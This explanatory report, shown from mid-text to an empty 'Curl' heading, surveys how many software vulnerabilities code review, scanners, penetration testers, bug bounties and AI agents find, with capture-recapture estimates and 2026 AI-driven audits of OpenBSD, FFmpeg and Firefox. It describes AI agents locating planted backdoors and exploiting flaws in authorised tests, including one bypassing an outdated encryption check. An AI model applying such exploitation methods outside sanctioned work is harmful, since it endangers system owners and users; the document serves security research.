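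Every flaw in the test was one that an AI system had already found, so the test leaves out flaws that AI systems tend to miss. The analysers also knew which files to examine. The 68% is best read as the chance that a cheap system can repeat an AI discovery when it knows where to look. Even then, all ten models missed some of the flaws, mostly in C infrastructure code.

*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) tested eight language models and found that they also raised false alarms, often flagging secure source code as vulnerable. With only black-box access to web applications, the models found few of the known flaws unless the researchers gave them a method to follow.

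### Backdoors in compiled programs

A hidden backdoor is more like a hidden objective than an accidental bug is, because someone planted it and wants it to stay unnoticed. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) added backdoors to open-source network programs, compiled the programs and gave them to AI agents without the source code, as described in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*. The agents had free tools for converting machine code into a more readable form. In most tasks, they had to name the exact function that contained the backdoor.

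The best model in the first round, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 49% of the time. The backdoors weren't well hidden, and the researchers thought a skilled human could find them fairly easily. One let an attacker run commands on a web server by sending an undocumented header. Claude Opus 4.5 found it in five minutes by listing the system functions the program used and flagging one that runs commands as suspicious for a web server.

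Opus 4.6 missed an even more obvious flaw. The researchers had changed dnsmasq, a program that assigns network addresses, so that it would run any command that arrived in a certain type of message. The model found the right function and the instruction that ran the command, but decided that this was probably a normal feature of dnsmasq and never checked where the command came from. A longer search wouldn't have helped, just as it wouldn't have helped the reviewer who judged MD5 a good choice.

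The amount of computation made a large difference. On Quesma's leaderboard, *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex scored 9% at its ordinary reasoning setting and 46% at its highest. These models all date from early 2026 or before, and the stronger ones released since would probably do better.

On clean programs, the models reported problems that weren't there 28% of the time. This rate varied widely between models. On one clean program (Quesma's *sozu-backdoor-detect-negative2*), 11 of 14 models never raised a false alarm, while two raised one on every run.

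Whether a given false alarm rate is tolerable depends on how rare backdoors are. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49% of the backdoors and flagged 17% of the clean programs. If half of all programs had backdoors, about three quarters of its alarms would be correct. In some benchmarks, including one from Amazon Web Services, half the samples are vulnerable. But if one program in 1,000 had a backdoor, only about one alarm in 350 would be correct. Grabowski and colleagues think a practical detector would need a false alarm rate below 0.001%. GPT-5.2 Codex had no false alarms at its highest setting, but the whole benchmark has only 33 tasks, far too few to establish a rate that low.

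### Why an AI system's clean verdict is hard to trust

An AI agent that suspects a flaw can usually test its suspicion by running the program. Luo, Zafar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Code-Augur* that no similar test follows when the agent decides that a piece of code is safe. The agent moves on, and if it was wrong, no later step reveals the mistake.

Their example is a flaw from AIxCC in Little CMS, a library that converts colours between formats. Before converting an image, the library checks that two descriptions of each pixel agree, which normally ensures that they have the same number of colour channels. But the check has a wildcard option that accepts any format. With the right file, an attacker can set the number of channels to 13 in one description and 1 in the other, and the program later reads past the end of a four-byte block of memory. An agent that reads the check but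 misses the wildcard will reasonably conclude that the code is safe.

Luo and colleagues built a system that makes the agent write the assumption behind each "safe" verdict as a line of code. In this case, the assumption is that the two channel counts are equal. A fuzzer then searches for an input that breaks the assumption. They use a fuzzer because a second language model would tend to miss the same unusual cases as the first. If the fuzzer finds such an input, either the code is vulnerable or the agent misunderstood the program and has to look again.

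In tests on flaws from AIxCC and a public vulnerability database, the system found between 34% and 370% more bugs than two strong competitors, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and Team Atlanta's winning entry. It also found 22 new vulnerabilities in widely used projects. AI agents therefore miss some flaws in code they have already read and approved. But the method works only where somebody can define "safe" precisely enough for a machine to check.

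## Different testing methods applied to the same software

Researchers who plant flaws in software know which ones a testing method missed. They have no complete list of the real flaws, but by running several methods on the same software, they can identify some that one method missed and another found. In most of the studies that have tried this, the methods found largely different flaws.

### Code review and a scanner on nine websites

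For a programming contest, nine professional teams each had 30 hours to build the same small website for taking a personality test and finding people to meet. Finifter and Wagner searched all nine versions for vulnerabilities in two ways for their 2011 paper, *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security*. Finifter reviewed the source code and confirmed each suspected flaw by exploiting it. They also ran Burp Suite, a commercial scanner that attacks a running site without access to its code, and checked its reports by hand.

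Finifter read about 21,000 lines in 26 hours, or one every four or five seconds. The Pvote review took 12 minutes a line, but some of the lines Finifter read were page layout or generated code that needed little attention.

The code review found 71 vulnerabilities and the scanner found 39. Only 19 were on both lists, so the two methods found 91 in all. The review's detection rate was therefore at most 78% and the scanner's at most 43%.

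Some of the misses were gaps in coverage. The scanner found none of the 16 site-wide weaknesses that the reviewer found, such as insecure password storage. Eight of the 20 flaws that only the scanner found were in code the reviewer had not read, in the frameworks (ready-made components) that the teams had built on.

Another eight were oversights, since Finifter had spotted a similar flaw elsewhere in the same program. Finifter had found nothing similar to the remaining four and may have lacked the knowledge to recognise them. A scanner applies the same check more consistently than a person, who can tire of repeating it.

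### Four methods on medical records software

In 2011, Austin and Williams compared four methods of finding vulnerabilities on two systems that store patients' medical records. A 2013 follow-up, *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques*, added a third system. The methods were static analysis, automated scanning of the running system, scripted penetration testing and exploratory penetration testing. Scripted testers follow test cases written in advance, while exploratory testers decide what to try as they go. No method found every type of vulnerability, and the sets of flaws they found were "largely orthogonal", meaning they hardly overlapped.

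*Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison on OpenMRS, a medical records system with almost four million lines of code. Clinics use it in countries including Haiti and Tanzania. Researchers ran the automated tools, and students in a graduate security course did the exploratory testing and part of the scripted testing.

| Method | Flaws found | Found by no other method | More severe flaws found | Share of all 329 more severe flaws |
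|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted penetration testing | 37 | 11 | 32 | 10% |
| Exploratory penetration testing | 185 | 157 | 165 | 50% |
| Automated scanning | 23 | 13 | 17 | 5% |
| Static analysis | 823 | 822 | 142 | 43% |

The four methods found 1,033 distinct flaws, but only 30 of them appeared in more than one method's results. Static analysis shared only one flaw with the other methods, error pages that revealed sensitive information about the system, and all four methods found it.

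Static analysis found by far the most flaws in total, but that total depends heavily on what counts as a separate flaw. In 220 cases, the tools flagged the same omission, a function that didn't specify which types of web request could call it. The researchers also accepted a report as correct if the weakness could lead to a breach, even if nobody had found a way to exploit it. The more severe flaws are a better basis for comparison, and exploratory testing found slightly more of those.

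Scripted testing found few flaws but had the widest coverage, with at least one flaw in each of the study's nine categories of web security risk. The other methods each found flaws in seven. Scanning scored low partly because the researchers gave the scanners only six recorded test cases to start from. They set this limit because one of the two tools needed so much memory that it kept crashing.

### Flaws found per hour

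The table below gives the number of flaws found per hour of work in both sets of studies. The OpenMRS figures are averages for teams of students.

| Method | OpenEMR | Tolven | PatientOS | OpenMRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted penetration testing | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Exploratory penetration testing | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 2.22 |
| Automated scanning | 71.00 | 22.00 | not run | 0.55 |
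| Static analysis | 32.40 | 2.78 | 11.15 | 1.17 |

Scripted testing fairly consistently found between half a flaw and one flaw an hour. The other methods' yields varied so much that planning an audit around any of them would be unwise.

Some of the variation comes from how studies count flaws. On OpenMRS, the scanners raised 787 correct alerts from only 23 flaws, an average of 34 alerts each. Elder and colleagues suspect that the earlier studies counted every alert as a flaw, which would explain much of the gap between 71 flaws an hour and 0.55. Detection rates also depend on who does the work. When the researchers used static analysis on OpenMRS, they found an estimated 18 to 32 flaws an hour, while the students found about one.

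Exploratory testing probably depends most on the tester. One person spent 15 hours on Tolven and found nothing, and another spent 14 hours on PatientOS and found one flaw. The OpenMRS students did much better, perhaps because they had already spent most of a course learning about security and working with that system.

Yield per hour also falls as more people search the same program, because they find many of the same flaws. The 62 students spent three hours each on exploratory testing and submitted 484 reports, or about eight per student. After the researchers removed duplicates and mistakes, 185 flaws remained, about one per hour of work. A typical student therefore found at most about 4% of what the whole class found.

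### Ten professionals on one network

Results from students may differ from what a paying client would get. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) paid ten professionals $2,000 each to attack the computer science network of a large university. The network had about 8,000 machines, and the university already checked it for vulnerabilities every month. The testers had access for four days and could actively work for up to ten hours.

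Together, the testers found 49 distinct vulnerabilities. Each found between three and 13. The average was seven, or 14% of the group's total, and the best two testers found 27% each.

Two flaws appeared on most of the testers' lists. Based on the individual totals, at least 39 of the other 47 appeared on only one list, so a second tester would rarely have found them again. Yet every tester found at least one critical flaw that gave system or administrator access. A client who hired any one of them would have learned that an attacker could take over machines on the network, but at least 73% of the known flaws would have been missing from the tester's list.

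A typical penetration test lasts one or two weeks, so a single tester would normally find more than these did. But in this study, the amount of active work a tester did was not related to success. The best testers checked the output of their automated tools carefully by hand, while the weaker ones relied on it too much.

Lin and colleagues also ran AI agents on the same network. Their own system, ARTEMIS, found nine valid flaws in its better configuration, more than all but two of the professionals. It missed a flaw that eight of the ten professionals found, in a remote-control program that has to be operated through a graphical interface. But it broke into an old server that none of the human testers got into. The testers gave up when their browsers would not load the server's page because its encryption was out of date. ARTEMIS worked from a command line, where it could switch off the check.

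The researchers then gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws that people had found but it had missed. It found each one with at least one level of hint, so it had the skill to exploit them but hadn't noticed them or had moved on too soon. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may handle graphical interfaces better. The experiment still shows that two groups of capable testers can have different blind spots for reasons that have little to do with how hard a flaw is.

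### Estimating the total from the overlap

Capture-recapture turns such overlaps into an estimate of how many flaws exist. Suppose that search A finds *a* flaws, search B finds *b*, and *m* flaws are on both lists. If B's flaws are a fair sample of all the flaws in the program, then the share of them that A also found, m/b, should be about the same as A's detection rate for the whole program, a/N, where N is the unknown total. Setting the two equal gives

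a / N = m / b, so N = ab / m

This is a variant of the calculation used with planted flaws. According to Briand and colleagues, a researcher named Basin proposed in 1973 that the flaws one tester finds could replace the planted ones.

For the nine websites, *a* is 71, *b* is 39 and *m* is 19. The estimated total is 71 × 39 / 19, or about 146 flaws, of which both methods missed about 55.

| Method | Flaws found | Estimated detection rate |
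|---|---|---|
| Code review | 71 | 49% |
| Scanner | 39 | 27% |
| Both together | 91 | 62% |

These figures depend almost entirely on one of the nine sites, whose developers had used no protection against cross-site scripting. That site contained 18 of the 19 flaws that both methods found. There, the review found 30 flaws and the scanner found 21, so the formula gives a total of 35, of which the two methods together would have found 94%. On the other eight sites combined, the review found 41 flaws and the scanner found 18, with one in common. The formula then gives a total of 738 flaws and a combined detection rate of 8%. With two flaws in common instead of one, the estimated total would have been 369.

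### Why the estimate goes wrong

The formula assumes that finding a flaw with one method makes it no more or less likely that the other method will find it too. Imagine a program with 100 flaws, 50 of them easy to find and 50 hard. Each of two searches has an 80% chance of finding a given easy flaw and a 10% chance of finding a given hard one. On average, each search finds 45 flaws, about 32 of which the other also finds. The formula then gives a total of about 62 flaws, so each search appears to have found 72% of the flaws when it found 45%.

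Now suppose the flaws that are easy for one search to find are hard for the other. Each search still finds 45 flaws, but only eight are on both lists. The estimated total rises to about 253, so each search appears to have found just 18% of the flaws.

Both errors probably affect the website figures. On the unprotected site, the same mistake recurred on page after page, where either method could find it. On the other sites, the reviewer found many design weaknesses that the scanner couldn't detect, and the scanner found flaws in code that the reviewer hadn't read.

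The OpenMRS results show how far apart an underestimate and an overestimate can be. The published counts imply that scripted and exploratory penetration testing had 24 flaws in common, which gives an estimated total of 285, but static analysis found 822 flaws that neither of them had found. Comparing static analysis with the other three methods combined gives an estimate of about 174,000, because they had only one flaw in common. The estimate of 285 is more useful, as long as it is read as covering only the flaws that penetration testers might find. Even then it may be too low, because students contributed to both kinds of testing and probably brought the same ideas to each.

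Running the same search twice is an especially poor way to estimate what it misses. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) tested 24 AI configurations by having each search the same real program for flaws twice. Each configuration consisted of a language model and the software that runs it as an agent. Depending on the model, both runs found between 35% and 83% of the flaws that either run found.

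With an overlap of 83%, capture-recapture implies that the two runs together found about 99% of the program's flaws. An overlap of 35% implies that they found at least 77%. But no configuration's two runs covered more than 60% of the 265 confirmed flaws found across all configurations, and there may have been others that none of them found. A model that finds the same flaws on every run looks thorough by this measure, even if there are others it always misses. Overlap between the findings of auditors of AI models could also overstate their coverage if the auditors share tools or assumptions.

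Using many different tools finds more flaws but can still miss some. Galea Curmi and Wilde found that 14% of the flaws were each detected by only one model, so dropping any of those models would have made the program appear to have fewer flaws. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) compared nine scanners on 194 passwords and keys known to be exposed in live web applications. All nine missed 27 of them (14%), which were found only through manual analysis and could not have been identified by comparing the scanners' results.

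### Tests on documents with known defects

Researchers have checked capture-recapture most thoroughly on software inspections, in which several people read the same document for defects. Briand and colleagues used results from NASA professionals who had read requirements documents containing 15 to 29 known defects, with six to eight readers per document. The researchers formed every possible team of two or more readers and compared each team's estimate with the true number of defects.

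The estimates were usually too low. A version of the method that makes the same assumptions as ab/m gave a typical estimate 45% below the true number of defects with two readers, and 34% below with three. For a document with 20 defects, the typical estimate with two readers would have been 11. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the method underestimated how many faults remained.

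This error is hard to correct. Briand and colleagues tried scaling up each estimate by the typical error on the other documents. This brought the average close to the true number but barely improved the estimates for individual documents, because those that had been far too low stayed too low and those that had been about right became too high. Some more complex formulas were closer on average but were occasionally far off, and one gave an estimate 15 times the true number.

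They concluded that teams of fewer than four are too small for the method. For larger teams of experienced readers, they recommended the jackknife, a version that allows for some defects being harder to find than others. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* reports that most evaluations made the same recommendation, but that there was little experience of using the method in practice. Asking readers to estimate what share of the defects they found may work about as well. In a study cited by Briand and colleagues, engineers' guesses of that share had a median error of zero.

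The ten professional penetration testers are a large enough group for the jackknife. Its simplest form estimates the total number of flaws by multiplying the number that only one person found by (k − 1)/k, where k is the number of people, and adding the result to the number of flaws found. For the university network, that gives 49 + 0.9 × 39, or about 84 flaws. By this estimate, the average tester found 8% of the flaws, the best two found 15% each, and all ten together found 58%.

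Those percentages are more likely to be too high than too low. At least 39 flaws must have been found by only one person to fit the published totals, and a larger number would raise the estimated total and lower the percentages. The estimated total also can't include flaws that none of the ten people would ever have found, which may include the one in the old server that only ARTEMIS could open.

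## Bug bounties and the age of vulnerabilities

Most of the searches described so far lasted hours or days, but developers of widely used software look for vulnerabilities year after year. Many publish records of what they and outsiders have found. Researchers can use these records to work out who found each flaw, how long it had been in the code and whether somebody else found it too. They can't calculate a detection rate, because the records list only flaws that somebody found.

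### Why the number of reports is a poor guide

The number of reports depends on how hard people look as well as on how many flaws there are. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter point out that vulnerability reports don't include how many people examined the software, how long they spent or how skilled they were. If reports decline, there may be fewer flaws left to find, or people may have lost interest in looking.

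Google ran something close to an experiment on this in July 2024, when it raised the rewards in its main bug bounty. The maximum for a flaw in its most important systems rose from $31,337 to $101,010. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio et al., 2025) compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. The rate at which outsiders found flaws in these systems rose from about one every three months to more than three a month. Google's software is very unlikely to have become ten times worse that quickly, so most of the extra flaws were probably already there before the rewards rose.

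The numbers are small, with about six flaws before the change and 20 after it. Google also launched a separate bounty for its cloud products that October, which may have drawn some of the extra attention. Wang and colleagues estimate that doubling rewards would bring in only about 20% more vulnerabilities overall. They suggest that people were already finding most of the easy flaws they could, but had effort to spare for the valuable ones. Existing participants turned towards high-value flaws, and a small group of very productive newcomers joined them.

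### Outsiders and staff find different flaws

Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, studied three years of bounties for Google's Chrome and Mozilla's Firefox browsers. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 bounties, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190. Bounties accounted for 28% of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. Each programme cost less than $200,000 a year, which the researchers considered good value compared with hiring full-time security staff. Most people who earned a reward earned only one.

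A later study, *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023), covers far more reports. It uses 25,358 valid security reports for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and 6,066 for Firefox. Outsiders submitted 48% of the Chromium reports and 30% of the Firefox reports. These shares are higher than those from 2013 partly because they include duplicates and reports that earned no reward. The remaining reports came from inside the two organisations. The study groups staff together with automated tools, so it gives no separate share for fuzzing.

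The two groups found different kinds of flaw. In Chromium, internal reports most often described a program reading or writing outside the block of memory set aside for it, while outsiders most often reported a program using memory it had already given up. About 79% of outsiders' Chromium reports concerned the stable releases that the public uses, compared with 50% of internal reports. If Google ended its bounty, its own staff would probably miss some of the flaws that outsiders find.

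Attackers may find yet another set of flaws. Atefi and colleagues identified 37 Chromium vulnerabilities and 18 Firefox vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited. The Firefox ones were most often in a component called XPConnect, but few of the reports from outsiders were about that component. Eighteen flaws are too few to prove much, but a bounty that draws many reports can evidently still leave gaps in the components that attackers target.

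### Why newcomers help more than extra time

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, examined 35 bounties on HackerOne, a platform that runs them for other organisations. The number of flaws found grew slightly faster than the number of people searching:

flaws found ∝ (number of searchers)^1.10

A programme with twice as many searchers had about 2.1 times as many finds, but most searchers soon stopped finding bugs. The frequency of a person's *k*th find in the same programme fell roughly as k^−1.85, which implies that for every 100 people who made a first find, about 28 made a second and one or two made a tenth.

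Maillart and colleagues attribute this to differences in skill and outlook. Each person has a limited stock of ideas about what might be wrong with a program, and has little left to try once those are used up. A newcomer brings different ideas. This resembles the earlier example of reviewers who could never find 10 of a program's 20 flaws, except that here the flaws each person can't find differ from person to person.

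People also stop searching a programme because they have better targets elsewhere. Across the 35 programmes, the number of bugs found each week fell after launch, following a pattern that would bring it to about a fifth of its starting level after a year, although Twitter's programme kept a nearly constant pace. For each new programme that opened in a given month, every existing programme also received about one fewer report. Maillart and colleagues had no data on how long anyone spent searching, so they couldn't tell whether people had run out of ideas or moved on to easier targets.

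The figure of 1.10 also comes from comparing different programmes. A company with more software probably has more flaws and attracts more searchers, so a company that recruited twice as many searchers for the same software might find fewer than twice as many flaws.

### How long vulnerabilities survive

A flaw's age at discovery shows how long everyone had missed it. Ozment and Schechter measured this for OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long prioritized security. The developers carried out an extensive security audit before version 2.2, and the researchers started their count with version 2.3, released in May 1998. Over the next seven and a half years, people reported 140 vulnerabilities, of which 87 were already in version 2.3. Half of those 87 lasted at least 2.6 years after that release.

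Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. This decline mattered because Eric Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* had questioned whether finding and fixing vulnerabilities made software safer. It found that the available data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery over long periods, which would suggest that there were too many flaws for fixes to noticeably reduce the supply.

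Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models of how discoveries slow down, and one fitted the data acceptably. Using that model, they estimated that people had found 67.6% of the original flaws by the end of the period, which implies about 129 original flaws, with 42 still in the code. But the model assumes that reports fell because flaws were running out. If reports fell because people were searching less, more than 42 flaws remained.

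Later researchers used each program's code history to date its flaws. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) extended the OpenBSD study to 2020 and added Firefox. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) covered 11 open-source projects, and TU Darmstadt's *Paper accepted at USENIX Security '22* gives the average lifetimes. In 2026, the investment firm Pebblebed published an analysis of about 125,000 bug fixes in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. It covers bugs in general, not only vulnerabilities. Slashdot's *How Long Does It Take to Fix Linux Kernel Bugs?* adds the median lifetime and the share of bugs that lasted more than five years.

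| Study | Software | Typical lifetime | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment and Schechter | OpenBSD, flaws present in 1998 | Median of at least 2.6 years | – |
| Shi and colleagues | OpenBSD, 1998–2020 | Median 1.3 years | 10% lasted over 7.3 years |
| Shi and colleagues | Firefox, 2011–2020 | Median 0.8 years | 10% lasted over 4.2 years |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | 11 open-source projects | Mean 4 years | About 2 years for Chromium, 7 for OpenSSL |
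| Pebblebed | Linux kernel, all bugs | Mean 2.1 years, median 0.7 | 13.5% lasted over 5 years; longest 20.7 |

Some of the differences come from how researchers decide when a flaw began. In 2017, OpenBSD's developers fixed a vulnerability by deleting a 64-line function. Of these lines, 63 dated from version 6.2 and one from version 4.5, released about eight and a half years earlier. Shi and colleagues used the later date in such cases, so the lifetimes in the table may be too short. When they used the earliest date instead, the lifetimes of 306 of the 1,630 Firefox vulnerabilities rose from less than a year to more than a year. Ozment and Schechter chose the earliest possible date when in doubt.

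Comparisons over time can exaggerate how much bug detection has improved. According to Pebblebed, 69% of the kernel bugs in the data that were introduced in 2022 were found within a year, compared with 0% for 2010. Better tools may explain part of this improvement, but a 2022 bug that takes ten years to find isn't in the data yet, whereas a similar bug from 2010 is. The 2022 figure will therefore fall as people find more bugs from that year.

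Because vulnerabilities can go unnoticed for a long time, researchers can later count the flaws in an old release that nobody knew about at the time. Shi and colleagues did this month by month for OpenBSD and week by week for Firefox. On average, OpenBSD had 3.9 such vulnerabilities per million lines of code and Firefox had 46. Both figures are minimums, since some flaws from those years may still be undiscovered. Firefox's higher figure may partly reflect its popularity, because more people look for flaws in it.

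### From a lifetime to a yearly rate

A lifetime gives a yearly detection rate if every flaw has the same constant chance of discovery. With a mean lifetime of L years, the share of flaws found in one year is

1 − e^(−1/L)

For the 11 projects, L is 4, so the rate is 1 − e^(−0.25), or about 22% a year. At that rate, 29% of the flaws would remain after five years. The same formula gives 39% a year for Chromium and 13% for OpenSSL. These rates combine the work of everyone who searches the code, including staff, outsiders and their tools, and they cover the years before the surge of AI-found flaws in 2026.

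They are also too high, because the average lifetime leaves out flaws that nobody has found. In OpenBSD, for example, the 87 known original flaws had a median lifetime of 2.6 years, which corresponds to a rate of 23% a year. But if there were really 129 original flaws, finding 87 of them in seven and a half years corresponds to only 14% a year. Researchers also measure lifetimes up to the fix, which may come weeks after the discovery, and this lowers the rates slightly.

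A more serious difficulty is that flaws don't all have the same chance of discovery. Linux kernel bugs had a median lifetime of 0.7 years, but 13.5% lasted more than five years. If every bug had the same chance of discovery, fewer than 1% would have lasted that long. People find many bugs within months but take years to find the rest, so a yearly discovery rate based on all bugs will be too low for new code and too high for code that people have searched for a decade.

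### What code review let through

Many of these flaws got past reviewers before they reached the public. In *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes*, Bosu and colleagues (2014) searched 267,046 review requests from ten open-source projects and identified 413 vulnerable changes, about one in 650. They concluded that code review can catch common types of vulnerability. But they searched by keyword, so they probably missed vulnerable changes that no reviewer had remarked on. The study counts vulnerabilities that reviewers caught, but has no count of those that reviewers missed.

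In their results, changes with more lines were more likely to be vulnerable, and long changes also strain a reviewer's attention the most. Changes by less experienced contributors were between 1.8 and 24 times more likely to be vulnerable, although experienced contributors wrote most of the vulnerable changes.

*Toward Effective Secure Code Reviews* (Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2023) came closer to measuring what reviewers miss. It covered PHP, a programming language for websites, and OpenSSL, the encryption library, which both require code review. The researchers searched 135,560 review comments for coding weaknesses that could lead to security problems, and compared the results with 378 known vulnerabilities in the two projects.

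Reviewers raised concerns in 35 of 40 categories of weakness, but mistakes in handling memory and other resources accounted for only 4% to 9% of their concerns, compared with 17% to 29% of the known vulnerabilities. Reviewers probably miss these mistakes more often than other kinds. The gap could also arise because memory errors tend to be dangerous, so a larger share of those that get through may be recorded as vulnerabilities.

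Spotting a weakness also didn't guarantee a repair. Developers tried to fix it in about 40% of cases and only acknowledged it in about a third. In 6% to 9% of cases, they accepted the change into the program while the discussion was unresolved. All of these cases would count as successes in a detection rate, even though some of the weaknesses may have reached users.

### How often two people find the same flaw

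Researchers began measuring rediscovery because of a dispute about whether fixing flaws is worthwhile. Leaving a flaw unpatched is dangerous if a second person is likely to find it soon, but if nobody else would ever have found it, a patch protects no one and may even alert attackers to it.

Early estimates of how often vulnerabilities are rediscovered were low. According to Atefi and colleagues, Ozment found that 7.7% of the vulnerabilities in a set of Microsoft security bulletins had more than one discoverer, but that was only 14 flaws. Finifter and colleagues put the rate for Chromium at 4.6%. Herr and colleagues later estimated that rediscovery was more common than the 1% to 9% reported in earlier work.

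These percentages are hard to compare because the rediscovery rate depends on how long a flaw stays open and how many people are looking for it. Atefi and colleagues report all three for each browser's stable releases and for the development versions that testers use.

| | Vulnerabilities found again | Average time to fix | Outside reporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium, development | 4.3% | 12 days | 198 |
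| Chromium, stable | 8.6% | 81 days | 1,297 |
| Firefox, development | 12.4% | 103 days | 285 |
| Firefox, stable | 9.3% | 74 days | 413 |

People rediscovered flaws in Chromium's development versions about three times as often per day as flaws in its stable releases. This is what one would expect if testers catch the easy flaws during development and leave the harder ones for the public release. Flaws in the stable releases look easier to find at first because they stayed open nearly seven times as long and more than six times as many outsiders reported flaws in those releases. In Firefox, the daily rates were about equal, but more people were searching the stable releases.

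An 8.6% chance of rediscovery over 81 days comes to about a third over a year, if the pace stays the same. That is close to the 39% derived from the lifetimes of Chromium's vulnerabilities. The true figure could be lower, because rediscoveries cluster in the first few days after the first report. It could also be higher, because staff who can see that a colleague has already reported a flaw have no reason to report it again.

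The rediscovery rate gives a rough idea of how quickly people will find the flaws that are still unknown. If those are as easy to find as the known ones, about two thirds of the unknown flaws in Chromium's stable releases would remain undiscovered after another year of searching by everyone involved. The share would probably be larger, since flaws that people have already missed are likely harder to find. Atefi and colleagues similarly conclude that people find a limited pool of flaws quickly, while others may stay hidden for a long time.

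We can't infer the number of unknown flaws from the rediscovery rate. Capture-recapture would estimate a large total from a low overlap, but it requires two searches of the same code, and developers change the code by removing each flaw soon after the first report. A company that fixed every flaw within an hour would have almost no rediscoveries, whether ten or ten thousand flaws remained.

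## What AI searches in 2026 found in already audited software

A stronger search of the same code can reveal flaws that earlier audits missed. In 2026, several developers of heavily audited software ran such searches with AI models. Any old flaw that a model found had been missed by every earlier reviewer, fuzzer and bounty hunter. But nobody knows how many flaws the models also missed, so the searches give a minimum number of earlier misses, not a detection rate.

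### How Anthropic searched

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected companies and open-source developers early access so that they could fix their software first. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the several weeks Anthropic's own staff had already spent looking for vulnerabilities.

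They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and one that processes raw data from the internet might get a 5. They then started many copies of the model, each on a different file, beginning with the highest-rated ones. The prompt amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program."

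Each copy read the code and ran the program to check suspected bugs. It then reported either no bug or a bug with an input that demonstrated it. Another copy filtered out reports of real but trivial bugs. Finally, professional contractors checked the most serious reports by hand before Anthropic contacted the developers.

The searches mostly targeted memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. The tool AddressSanitizer detects these errors as they happen, so an error demonstrated this way is unlikely to be a false alarm. Anthropic had earlier sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found by an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all 112 were real.

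### Two flaws that lasted for decades

The oldest flaw that Carlini and colleagues describe had been in OpenBSD for 27 years, in the code that tracks which parts of a message another computer has received. The code checked only one end of a range of data. This was normally harmless, but combined with a second mistake, it let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that accepted network connections. A human reviewer could easily have dismissed the danger, because it depended on two conditions that seem to contradict each other.

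Anthropic ran the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for a total of under $20,000, and got several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. If 14% of OpenBSD's remaining original flaws are found each year, as estimated earlier, about one in 60 would survive for 27 years. A system that once had more than a hundred flaws could well have one or two this old.

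Another flaw had been in FFmpeg, a video-processing library, for 16 years. Researchers have fuzzed FFmpeg so heavily that they have written papers on how to fuzz software of its kind. The program used a certain large number to mean "none" when labelling the parts of a video frame. Real videos have too few parts per frame to reach that number, and a fuzzer making random changes would be very unlikely to reach it either. Someone reading the code could have noticed the problem, but nobody did. The search of FFmpeg took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000. It also found several flaws that Carlini and colleagues consider important, though they think the 16-year-old one would be hard to exploit.

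### Firefox

Mozilla first worked with Anthropic to scan Firefox with Opus 4.6 and fixed 22 security bugs as a result. It then tried an early version of Mythos Preview. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that the model had identified. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rates 180 of them as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Its examples of recent AI-assisted finds include bugs that were 15 and 20 years old.

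Between the two searches, Mozilla built its own system for running models on its code, improved the instructions and spread the work across many machines. The rise from 22 to 271 therefore doesn't measure how much better the newer model was.

People were also searching harder in other ways. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Outsiders reported 41 of the 423, and fuzzing and other older techniques found about 37. Either group alone is larger than a typical month's total in 2025, although some of the outsiders probably used AI too.

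These figures give a rough estimate of how much Firefox's earlier searches missed. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, or 240 to 360 over the year. If all 271 flaws found later had been in the code throughout 2025, everyone searching Firefox that year found at most 47% to 57% of the flaws they could have found. Some of the 271 must have been newer, so the true limit is somewhat higher.

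These totals count individual bugs, but Mozilla groups bugs it finds internally under a few entries in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. For Firefox 150, it put 316 bugs under three entries, so someone counting entries would have counted them as three flaws.

Mozilla also learned from the model's failures. Outside researchers had previously found several ways out of the sandbox, the restricted process in which Firefox runs a website's code, and Mozilla had changed the browser's design to block the approach behind them. The logs showed the model repeatedly trying this approach and failing. These failed attempts are better evidence of safety than a report with no findings, which doesn't show whether anyone tried the approach.

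### Curl before and after the scan

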